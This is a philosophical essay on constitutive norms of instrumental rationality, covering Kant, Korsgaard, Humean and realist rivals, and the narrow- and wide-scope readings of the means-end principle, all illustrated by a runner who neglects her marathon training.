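# Constitutive constraints on instrumental reasoning and what they imply for an agent's goals

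## Ends, means and norms that belong to an activity

Instrumental rationality is the part of practical rationality that concerns adopting suitable means to one's ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) observed that most philosophers think it uncontroversial that reason requires this of us, but have not said why. Her answer, which descends from Immanuel Kant, is that the requirement to take the means belongs to the activity of pursuing an end, so anyone who pursues an end is subject to it. Philosophers call such a norm constitutive. If one norm of reason is constitutive, others may be too, and some of them might bear on which ends a person may hold.

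Most of what follows uses one example. Ana intends to run a marathon in May. She believes she can do so only if she trains through the winter, but she does not intend to train. She has not forgotten the race or changed her mind, and if a friend asks in November, she will say she is running in May. Something has gone wrong, and identifying it requires a few distinctions.

### What is wrong with Ana

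Suppose first that Ana merely wanted to run a marathon. She would not be failing in any way if she spent the winter without training, because everyone has more desires than they can act on, and it is normal for desires to conflict. If she intends to run, however, she has settled that she will. It looks incoherent to intend two things while believing that they exclude each other. Sharon Street draws a similar line between desiring and valuing. As Katsafanas (2018) reports her view in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, someone who values an end, and does not merely desire it, must also value whatever she is fully aware is necessary to it. Kant's word for the committed attitude is "willing", and to will an end, here, is to have committed oneself to bringing it about. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, recommends that we give up the model that relies only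 on beliefs and desires, and credit rational agents with a separate capacity for choice, though not everyone thinks that commitment takes more than belief and desire.

An end is what an agent has committed herself to in this way. Ana's marathon is a final end if she runs it for the sake of running, and an instrumental end if she runs it to get fit. Training would also be an instrumental end, with its own means, such as decent shoes and an early alarm. Means can serve an end in several ways. Training would help cause Ana to finish the race, running the first mile is part of running the marathon, registering meets a precondition, and a vaccination may prevent an illness that would have kept her at home.

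The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines a person as instrumentally incoherent if, at the same time, she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. She must believe that the means is necessary. Someone who intends to go to Alaska can decline to fly if she thinks a ship will do. She must also believe that she has to intend the means. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth, and knows that this will hurt, need not intend the pain, because it will come anyway, but she should intend to use her instruments. Finally, she must believe that she has to intend the means now. A first-year doctoral student need not yet intend to file the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to get round to it later. So Ana's case is a clear example only if she knows that the training will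 not happen by itself and that the winter will pass without it unless she decides now. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and practical reason, concluded from restrictions like these that real opportunities for instrumental incoherence may be very rare.

This doesn't settle whether Ana has a reason to train. If an unopened letter from a cardiologist warns her against hard exercise, then on most views of reasons she has a strong reason not to train, but her attitudes still fail to fit together. If she had never thought of running a marathon but a winter's training would do her a lot of good, she would have a reason to train, and she would not be incoherent if she didn't. The encyclopedia describes a madman who intends to start a nuclear war, knows that he must press a particular button to do so, and intends to press it. His attitudes cohere, but if reasons depend on what is of value rather than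 on what he wants, he has no reason to press the button.

Claims about what a person has reason to do, or ought to do, are therefore different from claims about whether her attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports considerable agreement that someone in Ana's state violates some requirement, but much less on which requirement it is or whether she *ought* to comply with it. Training is also not obviously the remedy, since she could give up the marathon instead. A later section considers whether that would do equally well.

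### Chess and houses

Constitutive norms are easiest to see in games. Sliding a piece of carved wood along a diagonal is a bishop's move only because the rules of chess make it one. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, contrasts constitutive rules, which make up a practice, with regulative rules, which guide people who take part in it. She points out that the rules of chess are both.

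Katsafanas looks at the aim of chess instead of its rules. Someone who moves the pieces legally but doesn't try to win or even draw is not really playing chess. He generalises this into a definition. An activity *A* constitutively aims at a goal *G* if and only if (i) every instance of *A* aims at *G*, and (ii) aiming at *G* is part of what makes something an instance of *A*. To derive a norm from this, he needs a further premise, which he calls Success: if an activity aims at *G*, then *G* is a standard of success for it and generates reasons for action. If moving the rook brings checkmate closer, the player has a reason to move it. She may have other reasons too, and can pass up a mate in two moves because she wants to try a new strategy.

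A father who plays to lose against his daughter is an apparent counterexample to the claim that chess-players aim at checkmate. Katsafanas replies that the father is playing a variant, or a more complex version, of chess, in which a further aim modifies or overrules the usual one. This reply is a little too easy, because if every counterexample counts as a variant, the claim starts to look like a decision about how to use the word "chess". That may be harmless for a game, since people can draw its boundaries as they like. It would matter a great deal for action, because constitutivists want to describe what we are all already doing.

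Korsgaard's favourite illustration is a house, which Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, presents through a builder's questions. If the builder asks why he should put a roof on, the answer is that without one the house will not be a habitable shelter. If he asks why it should be a habitable shelter, the answer is that this is what a house is, and anyone who still wants to know why has not understood what houses are. If he asks why he should not paint it fluorescent purple, the answer is that it would be ugly, but he can still ask why he should care about that, and what a house is gives him no reason to. A house that lets in the rain is therefore defective *as a house*, whereas an ugly house falls short of a standard that comes from somewhere else.

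Korsgaard thinks action is like this. According to Garnett's review of her book *Self-Constitution* (2009), she claims that anyone who is trying to act is thereby trying to conform to the principles of practical reason. If that is right, asking "why should I conform?" is as confused as the builder's question about shelter. The view is attractive because it would provide norms that apply to everyone who acts, whatever they want, without requiring belief in a realm of normative facts.

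### Why it must be possible to do it badly

Defining a thing by a norm can make the norm impossible to violate. If a house is by definition a habitable shelter, then a structure that gives no shelter is not a bad house, because it is not a house. Peter Railton, a critic of constitutive arguments, made this point about metals in a passage quoted in *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds* (Lindeman 2017). A chemist who finds that her sample has atomic number 82 has discovered that it is lead, not defective gold. Lindeman calls the missing property Violability: the fact that a norm applies to a thing must not imply that the thing satisfies it.

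Suppose that intending to run a marathon consisted partly in intending whatever one believes necessary for running it. Then Ana, who believes she must train but does not intend to, would not intend to run the marathon either. She would only be daydreaming about it, and nobody could accuse her of irrationality. The principle was supposed to be a norm that she violates, but it would only describe what having an intention involves. Some philosophers doubt that this problem can be solved. *Against All Reason?*, a sceptical paper about the instrumental norm, lists two criteria that any satisfactory version must meet, possible violation and "reasonable expectation", and argues that no version meets both.

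Korsgaard saw the problem, and conceded that a simple constitutive account explains the authority of the norm "rather too well". She answers that being a house, or being an action, is a matter of degree. Katsafanas similarly says that a plywood shack in the forest and a stone house that will last for centuries are both houses, but the stone one is a much better house. Chess seems to work similarly. Pauer-Studer says that if I move a pawn sideways by mistake, my opponent corrects me and we carry on, but if I keep doing it, my opponent will conclude that I have given up playing chess with her.

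This helps, but Silverstein points out a problem. If an action is less of an action the worse it is, then the norms of action apply less to a person the worse she acts, and the criticism loses force just when it should matter most. Lindeman objects that many things are subject to standards without having to be minimally good to count as what they are. Very bad coffee is still coffee, for example, and a very bad husband is still fully a husband.

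A better answer, it seems to me*,* would separate what makes something a house from what makes it a good one.

Silverstein considers a version of this on which a house is *for* sheltering people, partly because of what its builder intended, whether or not it keeps them dry. Likewise, a chess player aims at checkmate even if she loses every game. On this model Ana does intend to run the marathon, and that intention makes her answerable for taking the means, which she is neglecting. Silverstein thinks that functions and aims are not enough, and that constitutivists also need an account of what reasons are in non-normative terms. That seems fair, because Katsafanas relies on the premise Success to get from "she is aiming at this" to "she ought to do that", and a premise so central to the argument needs a defence.

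### Where norms come from: three views

On the Humean view, named after David Hume, a person uses reason to work out how to get what she already wants, but not to work out what to want. Ana has a reason to train because training serves something she cares about, and if she stopped caring, she would no longer have that reason. The view is often summarized as the claim that all practical rationality is instrumental. As a claim about coherence, this looks false, since it also seems incoherent to refuse to intend what one believes one ought to intend. It is more plausible as a claim that reasons depend on desires. Hume himself may not have held this view. Korsgaard (2022), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, an essay first published in 1999, denies that he believed in any principle of reason requiring us to take the means to our ends.

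Realists hold that there are truths about what we ought to do, independent of anyone's will, and that we detect them by reason. On this view, if Ana should take the means to her ends, it is because that is one of these truths. Markovits and Walden (2018), in *Kantian Constructivism*, object that this leaves it a brute fact that such truths bind us, and that anyone who disputes it will hear only insistence. Realists have a decent reply. Sarah's suffering is a reason for coldhearted Craig to help her even if he feels no urge to, and demanding that the reason also move him confuses what ought to move him with what does.

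Kantians agree with Humeans that reason does not come with a list of worthwhile ends, but they deny that this leaves everything to desire. They say that some principles belong to the form of a rational will and so have authority over anyone who has one. The requirement on Ana comes from her own willing of the marathon. Kant thought that the will is also the source of the categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on principles that one can will as universal law, which binds people whatever their ends.

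Two further labels overlap with these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that if there are normative truths, they are not fixed by normative facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. More loosely, the standpoint or procedure of practical reasoning fixes them. Whim alone does not. In an example from Markovits and Walden, June's liking for a smelly shoe does not by itself give her a reason to keep it, because the liking must first survive rational scrutiny. Constitutivism is the view that some norms of practical reason have authority because they are constitutive of action or agency.

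Philosophers often combine constructivism with constitutivism. A constructivist who says that correct reasoning settles what we ought to do must explain what makes the reasoning correct. She cannot appeal to independent normative facts without becoming a realist, so the natural alternative seems to be an appeal to what reasoning or acting essentially is. Baiasu (2016), in *Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy*, describes constitutivism as a way to defend the constructivist's hope of avoiding both realism and anti-realism. But one can hold either view without the other. T. M. Scanlon is a constructivist about right and wrong who denies that the bare structure of rationality can settle moral questions. Conversely, Lindeman notes that a constitutive account might explain the standards for hearts and other organs, which involve no reasoning.

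A constructivist need not be a Kantian. Street, a Humean constructivist, accepts that valuing an end involves valuing the necessary means. She also thinks there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who values making people suffer and who would have reasons to torture them. Korsgaard thinks agency itself rules this out.

Both accept the instrumental principle, but their disagreement leaves three questions about Ana. The first is whether the principle gets its authority over her from her desires, from an independent truth, or from what it is to will an end. The second is whether accepting the principle commits her to anything about which ends to have. Korsgaard argues that it does, because we can't be required to take the means to our ends unless other norms direct us to adopt certain ends. The third is which beings the principle binds. People can escape the rules of chess by no longer playing,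 but a norm that is constitutive of agency binds agents, so we need to know what counts as an agent and whether a creature or machine could pursue ends without being subject to the norm.

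## Why willing an end requires taking the means

### Kant's analytic claim

The usual starting point is a sentence in Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant writes that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensably necessary means to it that lie in his power, in so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. He calls this proposition analytic, by which he means that the concept of the subject contains the concept of the predicate, as the concept of a bachelor contains the concept of being unmarried. So anyone who thinks through what it is to will an end should find that it includes willing the means.

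Kant argues that to will something is to will it as one's own effect, which already involves thinking of "my causality as an acting cause, that is, the use of means". When Ana wills to run a marathon in May, she thinks of the run as something she will bring about, and she can only bring it about by doing things that lead to it. Hoping for dry weather in May is different, because she does not think of herself as its cause, so nothing follows about what she must do.

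Ana has to learn from experience or from a coach that a marathon takes a winter of training. Analysing the concept of willing supplies only the step from "I will the marathon, and training is the only way" to "I will the training". Kant says that advice about how to be happy would be just as analytic if we could form a determinate concept of happiness. He calls moral requirements synthetic, because there is no prior act of willing from which to extract them, and he thinks they therefore need a special defence.

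Readers disagree about whether the sentence describes willing or sets a norm for it. Kant uses it to explain how hypothetical imperatives are possible, or how "you ought to train" can apply to someone because of an end she has. Most commentators therefore read it as a norm. On H. J. Paton's 1947 reading, a fully rational person always wills the means, but we are not fully rational, so what such a person does appears to us as something we *ought* to do. The sentence's qualification about the influence of reason allows for people like Ana, over whom reason has less influence than it should.

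On the descriptive reading, Kant is only saying what willing is. Ana willed to do whatever a marathon takes before she knew what that was. Once she learns that it takes training, willing the run is the same as willing the training. The qualification about reason then concerns knowledge, because we use reason to find out the means. Ana can fail to will a means she has not discovered, but if she knows the means and does not will it, she does not will the end. A hypothetical imperative is then information about what produces what, which is useful to people who have the end. Kant's texts offer some support for this reading. He remarks that a doctor's prescription for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are of equal worth, in so far as each achieves its purpose, and in the *Critique of Practical Reason* he classes rules of skill as theoretical principles. It is also odd for someone to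 announce that she is going to run in May, that she has to train for it, and that she isn't going to train. Perhaps she lacks the intention she claims to have.

Both readings have problems. The normative reading needs a claim about perfectly rational agents, but Kant says he is analysing volition, which is a different subject. The descriptive reading fits his words, but it implies that Ana is not irrational, because she does not really will the marathon. Korsgaard wants to keep both the containment and the possibility of failure, and she begins by arguing that the main rivals to a Kantian account cannot explain the norm.

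### What is wrong with the Humean explanation

Korsgaard claims in her 1997 paper that empiricists in the tradition of Hume cannot explain how the instrumental principle guides anyone. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A principle of reason must be able to guide the people it applies to.
2. A principle can guide a person only if she can fail to follow it.
3. On the Humean view, a person's end is whatever she wants most, and what she wants most shows in what she pursues.
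4. So if she knows that some means is necessary to a thing and does not take it, she did not want that thing most, and it was not her end.
5. So nobody can knowingly fail to take the means to her ends, and the principle guides nobody.

Suppose that Ana spends a December morning in bed instead of running. By premise 3, she wanted the warm bed more, so the warm bed was her end, and she took effective means to it. She can only be mistaken about the facts, for example by thinking that a few weeks of jogging in April will be enough. Hume seems content with this, since he says that our passions give way as soon as we discover that we were wrong about the means. *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) illustrates the charge with the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who has no authority precisely because he orders only what will happen anyway, so nobody disobeys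 him.

Humeans should reject premise 3, and many would. A desire can be strong without prevailing on a particular morning. We might judge the strength of Ana's desire to run by what she plans, regrets and would choose after an hour of calm thought, in which case her end can differ from what she pursues. But the Humean must then explain why she ought to act on the desire she would have after calm reflection rather than the one she has in bed. If reason favours the calm desire, then reason does more than find means, which the Humean denies. If it doesn't, then one desire merely prevailed over the other, and it is hard to see where Ana went wrong.

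Stephen Finlay's *Against All Reason?* responds differently, by rejecting the general instrumental norm. In its place, each desire for an end generates its own requirement to pursue the means to that end. Finlay worries that if we accept one norm of reason that is independent of desire, there seems to be no principled ground for refusing others. His account avoids the charge that the general norm is idle, since it contains no such norm. But it seems less able to explain what changes when Ana *decides*. On his account, her desire to run requires her to train and her desire for warm mornings requires her to stay in bed, even though her decision was supposed to have settled the conflict between them.

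### What is wrong with the realist explanation

A realist would say that Ana is ignoring a truth about what she ought to do. Korsgaard calls the traditional version of realism "dogmatic rationalism" and objects that it cannot explain how the instrumental principle motivates us.

Suppose Ana accepts the truth that one ought to take the necessary means to one's ends, and applies it. She reasons that she wills the marathon and that training is necessary for it, and she concludes that she ought to train. This conclusion is a new belief, which she must still apply in order to train. If applying it takes a further truth, such as "one ought to do what one believes one ought to do", she can accept that one as well and still not train. Lewis Carroll made the same point about logic in 1895, in a dialogue in which a tortoise grants every premise of an argument, including the premise that the conclusion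 follows from the others, and still declines to draw the conclusion. However many principles a person believes, at some point she has to *reason* in accordance with one.

This shows that following the instrumental principle takes more than believing it, but the principle could still be an independent truth. A realist can reply that a rational person responds to such truths directly, without consulting another truth that tells her to. That is a respectable answer, but it relies entirely on the idea of a rational person, and the realist still has to explain why responding in this way is part of being rational. Korsgaard thinks the explanation is autonomy, in that the agent gives herself the requirement when she wills the end.

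### Making oneself the cause

Korsgaard's positive account takes up Kant's remark about causality. On her account, to will an end is to set oneself to bring it about, and so to commit oneself to being its cause. An agent's means are the causes of the end that are available to her. Someone who sets herself to cause an end has therefore already set herself to take the means, and she needs no further principle to connect the two. Wallace, who also believes in a separate capacity for choice, describes her account as a normative interpretation of that capacity. For Korsgaard, choosing is a first-personal act by which a person binds herself, which is quite different from noticing which of her desires is strongest.

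In September, Ana would like to run a marathon, just as she would like to speak Portuguese, and she can go on liking the idea for years without acting on it. In October she decides to run one in May, which commits her to taking whatever steps that requires. When a coach tells her in November that she will have to train through the winter, she learns something about running, but she doesn't acquire a new obligation from a new source. If she then seriously asks whether to train, she is reopening the question of whether to run. She can't treat the marathon as settled while leaving the training open, because deciding to run included deciding to do what running requires.

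This is meant to answer both complaints. Ana can fail to follow the principle, because what she has committed herself to may differ from what she most feels like doing. Accepting the principle also involves being moved by it, since willing the marathon already involves starting to take the means.

The regress may still be a problem for Korsgaard. If acting for a reason means letting a principle guide you, we can ask whether following that principle also requires guidance. If it does, you need another principle. If it doesn't, some rational activity needs no guidance, and it is no longer obvious why the Humean was wrong to leave guidance out. Korsgaard's best reply is probably that the instrumental principle is the form Ana's activity takes when she pursues an end, rather than something she follows as she might follow a recipe. That stops the regress, but it makes it harder to see how Ana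 could pursue an end and fail to take the means.

### A principle that is not itself hypothetical

Korsgaard returned to the subject nearly three decades later in *How We Can Be Free* (2024), arguing that Kant had misunderstood his own principle. She notes that he uses "hypothetical imperative" for the command alone, so "you ought to train" is hypothetical because it applies only to people who will to run a marathon. But the whole conditional, "if you will to run a marathon, you ought to train", holds for everyone with a body like ours, including people who have no intention of running one. The conditional rests on what she calls the formal hypothetical imperative, the principle of taking the means to one's ends. This principle is not hypothetical, because it applies to every rational being, whatever she wants.

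Thomas Hill, another interpreter of Kant, disagrees. He counts an imperative as hypothetical if it yields no specific prescription until we know the person's ends, and the formal principle prescribes nothing specific for Ana until we add that she is going to run. Some of this disagreement is about the word "hypothetical". Hill agrees that a fully rational person would follow the principle, and that we can establish it without premises about what human beings happen to desire. Those two points seem to be most of what Korsgaard needs.

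Kant thought that a hypothetical imperative gets its power to move us from our desire for the end, and that the moral law needs a special defence because it has no such desire behind it. Korsgaard replies that desire is not the source of this power even in the hypothetical case. A duty to look after one's health would give a person reason to exercise whether or not she desired to be healthy, and a desire for the end can cause a desire for the means in someone who wills neither. One objection is that if the training turns out to be so horrible that Ana loses all desire to run, she no longer has to train, which suggests that the requirement came from her desire after all. Korsgaard answers that what a person wills is a whole action, such as "train in order to run the marathon". Desire may lead Ana to consider this action, and disgust may lead her to drop it, but training is required only because,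 and only while, she wills it for the sake of the run.

Sometimes a person wills an end but sees no way to reach it. If every race Ana could get to is full, she can only resolve to do whatever she legitimately can, once she knows what that is. Kant calls the object of such an indefinite volition a wish. The case shows that a person can be committed to taking the means before there is any particular means to commit to.

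On Korsgaard's view, the instrumental principle and the moral principle both come from the idea of action as rational causality, in which the agent herself is a cause. She makes her action effective by taking the means, and she makes its effects her own by acting on a law she has chosen. Whether acting on a chosen law commits her to a universal moral law is a separate question. Korsgaard acknowledges that Kant did not think the two principles share this origin. In *Religion within the Limits of Reason*, he imagines a being who calculates perfectly well how to satisfy its inclinations without ever suspecting that there is a moral law.

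*How We Can Be Free* also considers whether we are active in this way at all. When we look inward we find only one thought after another, and something other than our own reasoning may be causing their rational order. Korsgaard accepts that we cannot rule this out, and points out that it threatens Ana's decision to train just as much as anyone's decision to keep a promise. She imagines a person who knows that a device in her brain is determining her thoughts today. Trying to outguess the device doesn't help her decide whether to work or go shopping, and she has to decide as if she were free. This is a good account of how things must look to someone deliberating, but it gives her no evidence that she is in fact free, and Korsgaard does not claim that it does.

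Giving the instrumental and moral principles one source makes it harder to stay close to Kant. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* objects that Korsgaard's reading makes his distinction between analytic and synthetic imperatives unintelligible and conflates the norms of instrumental reasoning with those of morality. It also objects that the reading weakens the authority of pure practical reason to criticise instrumental choices from a separate standpoint. The paper instead grounds hypothetical imperatives in standards of theoretical knowledge and practical efficiency. This has some force as an interpretation of Kant but is weaker as an objection to the account itself, because two principles can share a source and still differ in content. Someone who plans a fraud efficiently, for example, satisfies the instrumental principle but violates the moral one.

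### How anyone can will an end and fail

Korsgaard's account must explain how Ana's failure is possible. If willing the marathon includes willing the training, Ana does not will the marathon. If it doesn't, Kant's claim is false and the norm needs some other basis. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay tests the versions offered by Henry Sidgwick, Jean Hampton and Korsgaard against his criteria of reasonable expectation and possible violation, and concludes that there is no instrumental norm of reason.

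Korsgaard answers that some attempts at volition fail to meet its constitutive standards. She considers it misleading to call particular hypothetical imperatives analytic, because the word suggests that we could not fail to conform to them, in which case they would not be imperatives. Her examples of failure are people made inert by depression, people paralysed by terror, and people who cannot face a painful means. Ana intends to be the cause of the run, but something is getting in the way.

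The demand that a norm be violable faces a deeper difficulty. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, argues that constitutivists undermine their own view if they accept Korsgaard's version of this demand. Jeremy Fix sets out the argument in *The Error Condition*. Constitutivists say that acting commits a person to following certain principles because a capacity to act is, in part, a capacity to follow them. But if a principle binds only those who can violate it, then a capacity to act is equally, in part, a capacity to violate those principles. Nothing about acting would then favour following them over violating them, so acting would not commit a person to following them.

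Lavin's solution is to adopt a weaker requirement, which he calls the logical interpretation. On this interpretation, the instrumental principle applies to Ana as long as something would count as violating it, such as willing to run in May and knowingly refusing to train, even if she is incapable of doing this herself. The stronger, imperatival interpretations require that she be capable of violating the principle, whether through a mistake about the facts or, on the strongest version, through a purely practical error. Lavin also objects that these interpretations leave no room for a perfectly rational agent, whose will is correct by its own nature and not by luck.

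This affects the argument against the Humean, because its second premise was that a principle can guide a person only if she can fail to follow it. If Lavin is right, that premise is too strong. A Humean who *defines* a person's end as whatever she pursues still faces the objection, since that definition makes it impossible to describe a case in which she knowingly neglects the means. But other Humeans say only that, as a matter of psychological fact, people always pursue what they most desire. They can describe such a case, even if they think it never happens. Korsgaard's argument works against them only if she keeps the stronger premise, which threatens her own position.

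Fix thinks Lavin has found a real problem but misidentified its source. The problem comes from treating violation as something an agent *does*, as if complying and deviating were two activities like sitting and standing. If there were a separate capacity for each, Ana would have to settle which one to use, and any answer would be another instruction she could comply with or deviate from. If a single capacity were for both, its principle would be to comply and deviate at once, which nobody can do. Lavin's logical interpretation has the same problem, because it still treats deviating as something that some possible agent does.

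Fix instead distinguishes what a person can do, given a capacity, from what can go wrong when she exercises it. Only something that can walk can trip, but tripping is not a second skill. Gilbert Ryle likewise treated spelling as a competence and the possibility of misspelling as a liability. So if the capacity to act is partly a capacity to take the means to one's ends, someone who neglects the means exercises that capacity badly by its own standard. The error need not come from a false belief. A soldier who turns left on the order "right turn" may have heard the order and known his right from his left. Fix still thinks perfect rationality is possible. A person whose capacity is fully developed succeeds because of her skill, though outside events can still make her fail, as when a tornado ruins her sandcastle.

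This seems to answer Lavin. It lets constitutivists say that a norm of action requires the possibility of error without saying that agency is partly a power to err. It also doesn't have to excuse a person who fails, because some failures come from a defect in her own capacity rather than from outside.

Fix's version of the principle, however, requires an agent to take *sufficient* means. In *The Instrumental Rule* he defends this against the usual view that she must intend the means she believes necessary. A sailor who sets out for the edge of the earth may intend every means he thinks necessary, and his attitudes may fit together, but he is bound to fail because there is no edge. His action is defective by Fix's rule, though he complies with the usual one. Error is therefore easy to find under Fix's rule, since anyone's means can turn out to be insufficient. But Ana's problem was that her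 attitudes did not fit together, and an account of that still has to explain why she counts as willing the marathon while she neglects it.

Tripping is a good model for a runner who sleeps through one alarm, but Ana has known for months what she has to do. Fix also counts neglect as an imperfection of action, which fits her case better, though the longer she neglects her training, the less reason there is to say that she is exercising her will badly rather than that she has stopped exercising it. The rest of her behaviour keeps the first description plausible. She turns down a wedding invitation for the weekend of the race, sets an alarm that she then ignores, and is embarrassed when her friend asks how the training is going. A person who was only daydreaming about a marathon would have no need to do any of this. If these signs disappear too, and all that remains is what she says when people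 ask about the marathon, then the descriptive reading of Kant is probably right that she no longer wills to run it.

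## What is required: taking the means or giving up the end

Suppose that in November Ana still wills the marathon and knows that she has to train for it, but does not intend to train. She can correct this by forming the intention to train, giving up the marathon, or no longer believing that a marathon takes a winter of training. Philosophers disagree about whether all three would satisfy the instrumental principle, and much of the disagreement is about where the word "requires" belongs in the principle.

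On the narrow-scope reading, "requires" comes after the "if":

> If you intend *E* and believe that *M* is necessary for *E*, then rationality requires you to intend *M*.

On the wide-scope reading, it governs the whole conditional:

> Rationality requires of you that, if you intend *E* and believe that *M* is necessary for *E*, you intend *M*.

On both readings, someone who has the end and the belief but does not intend the means violates the requirement. On the narrow reading, rationality requires Ana to intend to train, and only that intention meets the requirement. If she drops the marathon or the belief, the requirement stops applying to her, but she has not met it. On the wide reading, rationality does not require her to intend to train in particular, and she can also meet the requirement by dropping the marathon or the belief.

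Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, gives a more exact version of the wide reading. Rationality requires of a person that, if at time *t* she intends that *e*, believes *e* will come about only if *m* does, and believes *m* will come about only if she intends it at *t*, then she intends *m* at *t*. The third condition excludes cases like the dentist's, in which something necessary will happen whether or not anyone intends it.

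### Poisoners and sapphire rings

The case for the wide reading starts from ends that people should not have. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* describes someone who wants to poison a wealthy aunt for her money. If you want to poison your aunt, you ought to use cyanide. This person does want to poison his aunt, so it seems to follow that he ought to give her cyanide, which is absurd. Finlay gives a milder case in *Against All Reason?*, in which a man sets out to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and finds he can get one only by stealing it. The reasonable thing is to give up on the ring, but on the narrow reading he would then be failing to do what reason commands.

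Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because a person would create a reason just by adopting an end. Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, cites a 1981 article by Michael Bratman on the problem. The wide reading avoids it, since the man with the ring in mind can comply by giving up that end.

Wallace explains the wide reading by analogy with belief. Modus ponens takes us from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q*. But believing both premises doesn't mean you ought to believe *q*, because *p* may be a silly thing to believe, in which case you should stop believing it. Logic constrains combinations of beliefs, and on the wide reading the instrumental principle constrains combinations of intentions and beliefs in the same way. John Broome had argued in *Normative requirements* (1999) that such requirements, rather than reasons, govern correct reasoning about both belief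 and intention.

But the bootstrapping argument refutes the narrow reading only if we ought to do whatever rationality requires of us, or at least have a reason to do it. A defender of the narrow reading can deny this assumption and say that rationality requires the poisoner to intend to use cyanide, given the rest of his attitudes, even though he has no reason to use it. Broome now regards the assumption as an open question. Grammar requires us to match verbs with their subjects, and convention requires us to shake with the right hand, but we can still ask whether we have reason to comply. He says he was careless when he used to write "ought" for the requirements of rationality.

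So the narrow reading is still tenable, but it seems to allow conflicting requirements. Suppose the poisoner believes that he ought not to use cyanide. It also seems irrational to intend what one believes one ought not to do, so on the narrow reading rationality requires him both to intend to use cyanide and not to intend it. On the wide reading, he can satisfy both requirements by giving up the plan to kill his aunt.

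### Are the three ways out equally good?

If Ana persuades herself, without evidence, that six weeks of jogging will be enough, her attitudes fit together again. But she has hardly become more reasonable, and the wide reading seems to treat this solution as equal to training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* calls this the symmetry objection, which Mark Schroeder, Niko Kolodny and others have pressed. It adds that giving up the marathon looks more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

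The jogging case is easier to answer. Beliefs should follow the evidence, and Ana has no evidence that six weeks is enough, so she has fixed one fault by adopting an unsupported belief, which is another. The instrumental principle doesn't need to forbid this if a norm for belief already does.

The complaint relies on our sense that Ana has escaped the requirement, which seems to me poor evidence about which form the requirement takes. A town might require everyone who keeps a dog to license it, or it might forbid people to keep unlicensed dogs. Someone who gives her dog away seems to escape the first rule and comply with the second, but the town could fine exactly the same people under either.

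The objection still has some force if the principle is supposed to guide reasoning. Ana can reason from her intention to run, and her belief that she must train, to an intention to train, but she can't reason in the same way from her lack of an intention to train to the belief that training is unnecessary. The wide-scope principle rules out a combination of attitudes but doesn't specify which of them she should change, so a full account of how to reason about means has to add to it.

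Another difficulty arises when a person can't give up an end. A ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Suppose he can't change either attitude. Then he can satisfy the wide-scope requirement only by intending the murder. If he ought to satisfy it, and ought to do whatever is necessary for what he ought to do, then he ought to intend the murder, and the bootstrapping problem returns.

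According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman answers that our reason to be coherent comes from our reason to govern ourselves. Someone who can't revise an end can't govern himself in that part of his life, so he no longer has this reason to be coherent. John Brunero objects that the ruler may not know he can't revise his end. He may deliberate carefully and decide on the murder, which looks like self-government.

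We can also question whether a person who ought to do something also ought to take the necessary means. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and has to accept the commission to do so. But if he accepts, he will probably never write the review, so perhaps he ought not to accept. This reply has a problem too, because if he ought to write the review and also ought to decline the commission, he can't do everything he ought to do.

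### Logic and the acorns

Neither reading explains why intending an end creates such a requirement when merely desiring it does not. Korsgaard answered that to will an end is to commit oneself to being its cause. Broome and Wallace both look for an explanation in the nature of intention, without her further claim that a person who chooses an end endorses it.

Broome appeals to the same logic that governs beliefs. As Wallace sets out his account, to believe a proposition is to take it to be true, and to intend something is to be set to make a proposition true. In Ana's case the propositions are these:

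(a) I will run the marathon in May.

(b) I will run it only if I train.

(c) I will train.

If (a) and (b) are true, (c) must be true. Ana is set to make (a) true and believes (b). If she is not also set to make (c) true, she is thwarting the aim that makes her attitude to the marathon an intention. A desire is different because a person who merely desires to run is not yet set to make anything true.

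Wallace calls the account elegant but offers a counterexample. He intends to reach work in time for a class at eleven. To do so he must set off in the car before half past ten, and because acorns cover the street, he must also crush many of them. "I will crush acorns" follows from his premises just as "I will set off by half past ten" does. But it would be very odd to say that rationality requires him to intend to crush acorns.

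Broome replies that the driver is set to make both propositions true but needs to intend only the necessary means, whereas crushing acorns is a necessary consequence. Wallace then asks how to tell means from consequences, and what intending something adds to being set to make it true. The second question is more damaging, because being set to make something true was supposed to explain what is distinctive about intending, but it turns out to be a broader attitude that also covers crushing the acorns.

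Broome's more exact 2005 formula does exclude the acorns, because the driver will crush them whether or not he intends to. It might also suggest a repair. If Ana will train only if she intends to, then (a) and (b) imply that she intends to train, and she must be set to make that true too. Nothing similar follows about the acorns. But being set to have an intention is not the same as having it, so the argument doesn't quite show that Ana must intend to train.

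### Wallace's explanation from belief

Wallace proposes to derive the requirement from norms for belief. You can want global warming to stop immediately while believing this is impossible, but you can't intend to do something you believe you can't do. On his view, intending an end involves believing that you can achieve it. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that a person who intends to do something believes that she *will* do it, but Wallace doesn't need this.

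If Ana is minimally aware of her own mind, she now has three beliefs:

1. It is possible that I run the marathon.
2. It is possible only if I intend to train.
3. I do not intend to train.

They can't all be true, so her failure to intend the means leaves her with inconsistent beliefs, which everyone already agrees is a fault. She can remove the inconsistency by intending to train or by giving up the marathon, as the wide reading allows. The account also handles the acorn case, because the driver doesn't believe that his arrival depends on his *intending* to crush any acorns.

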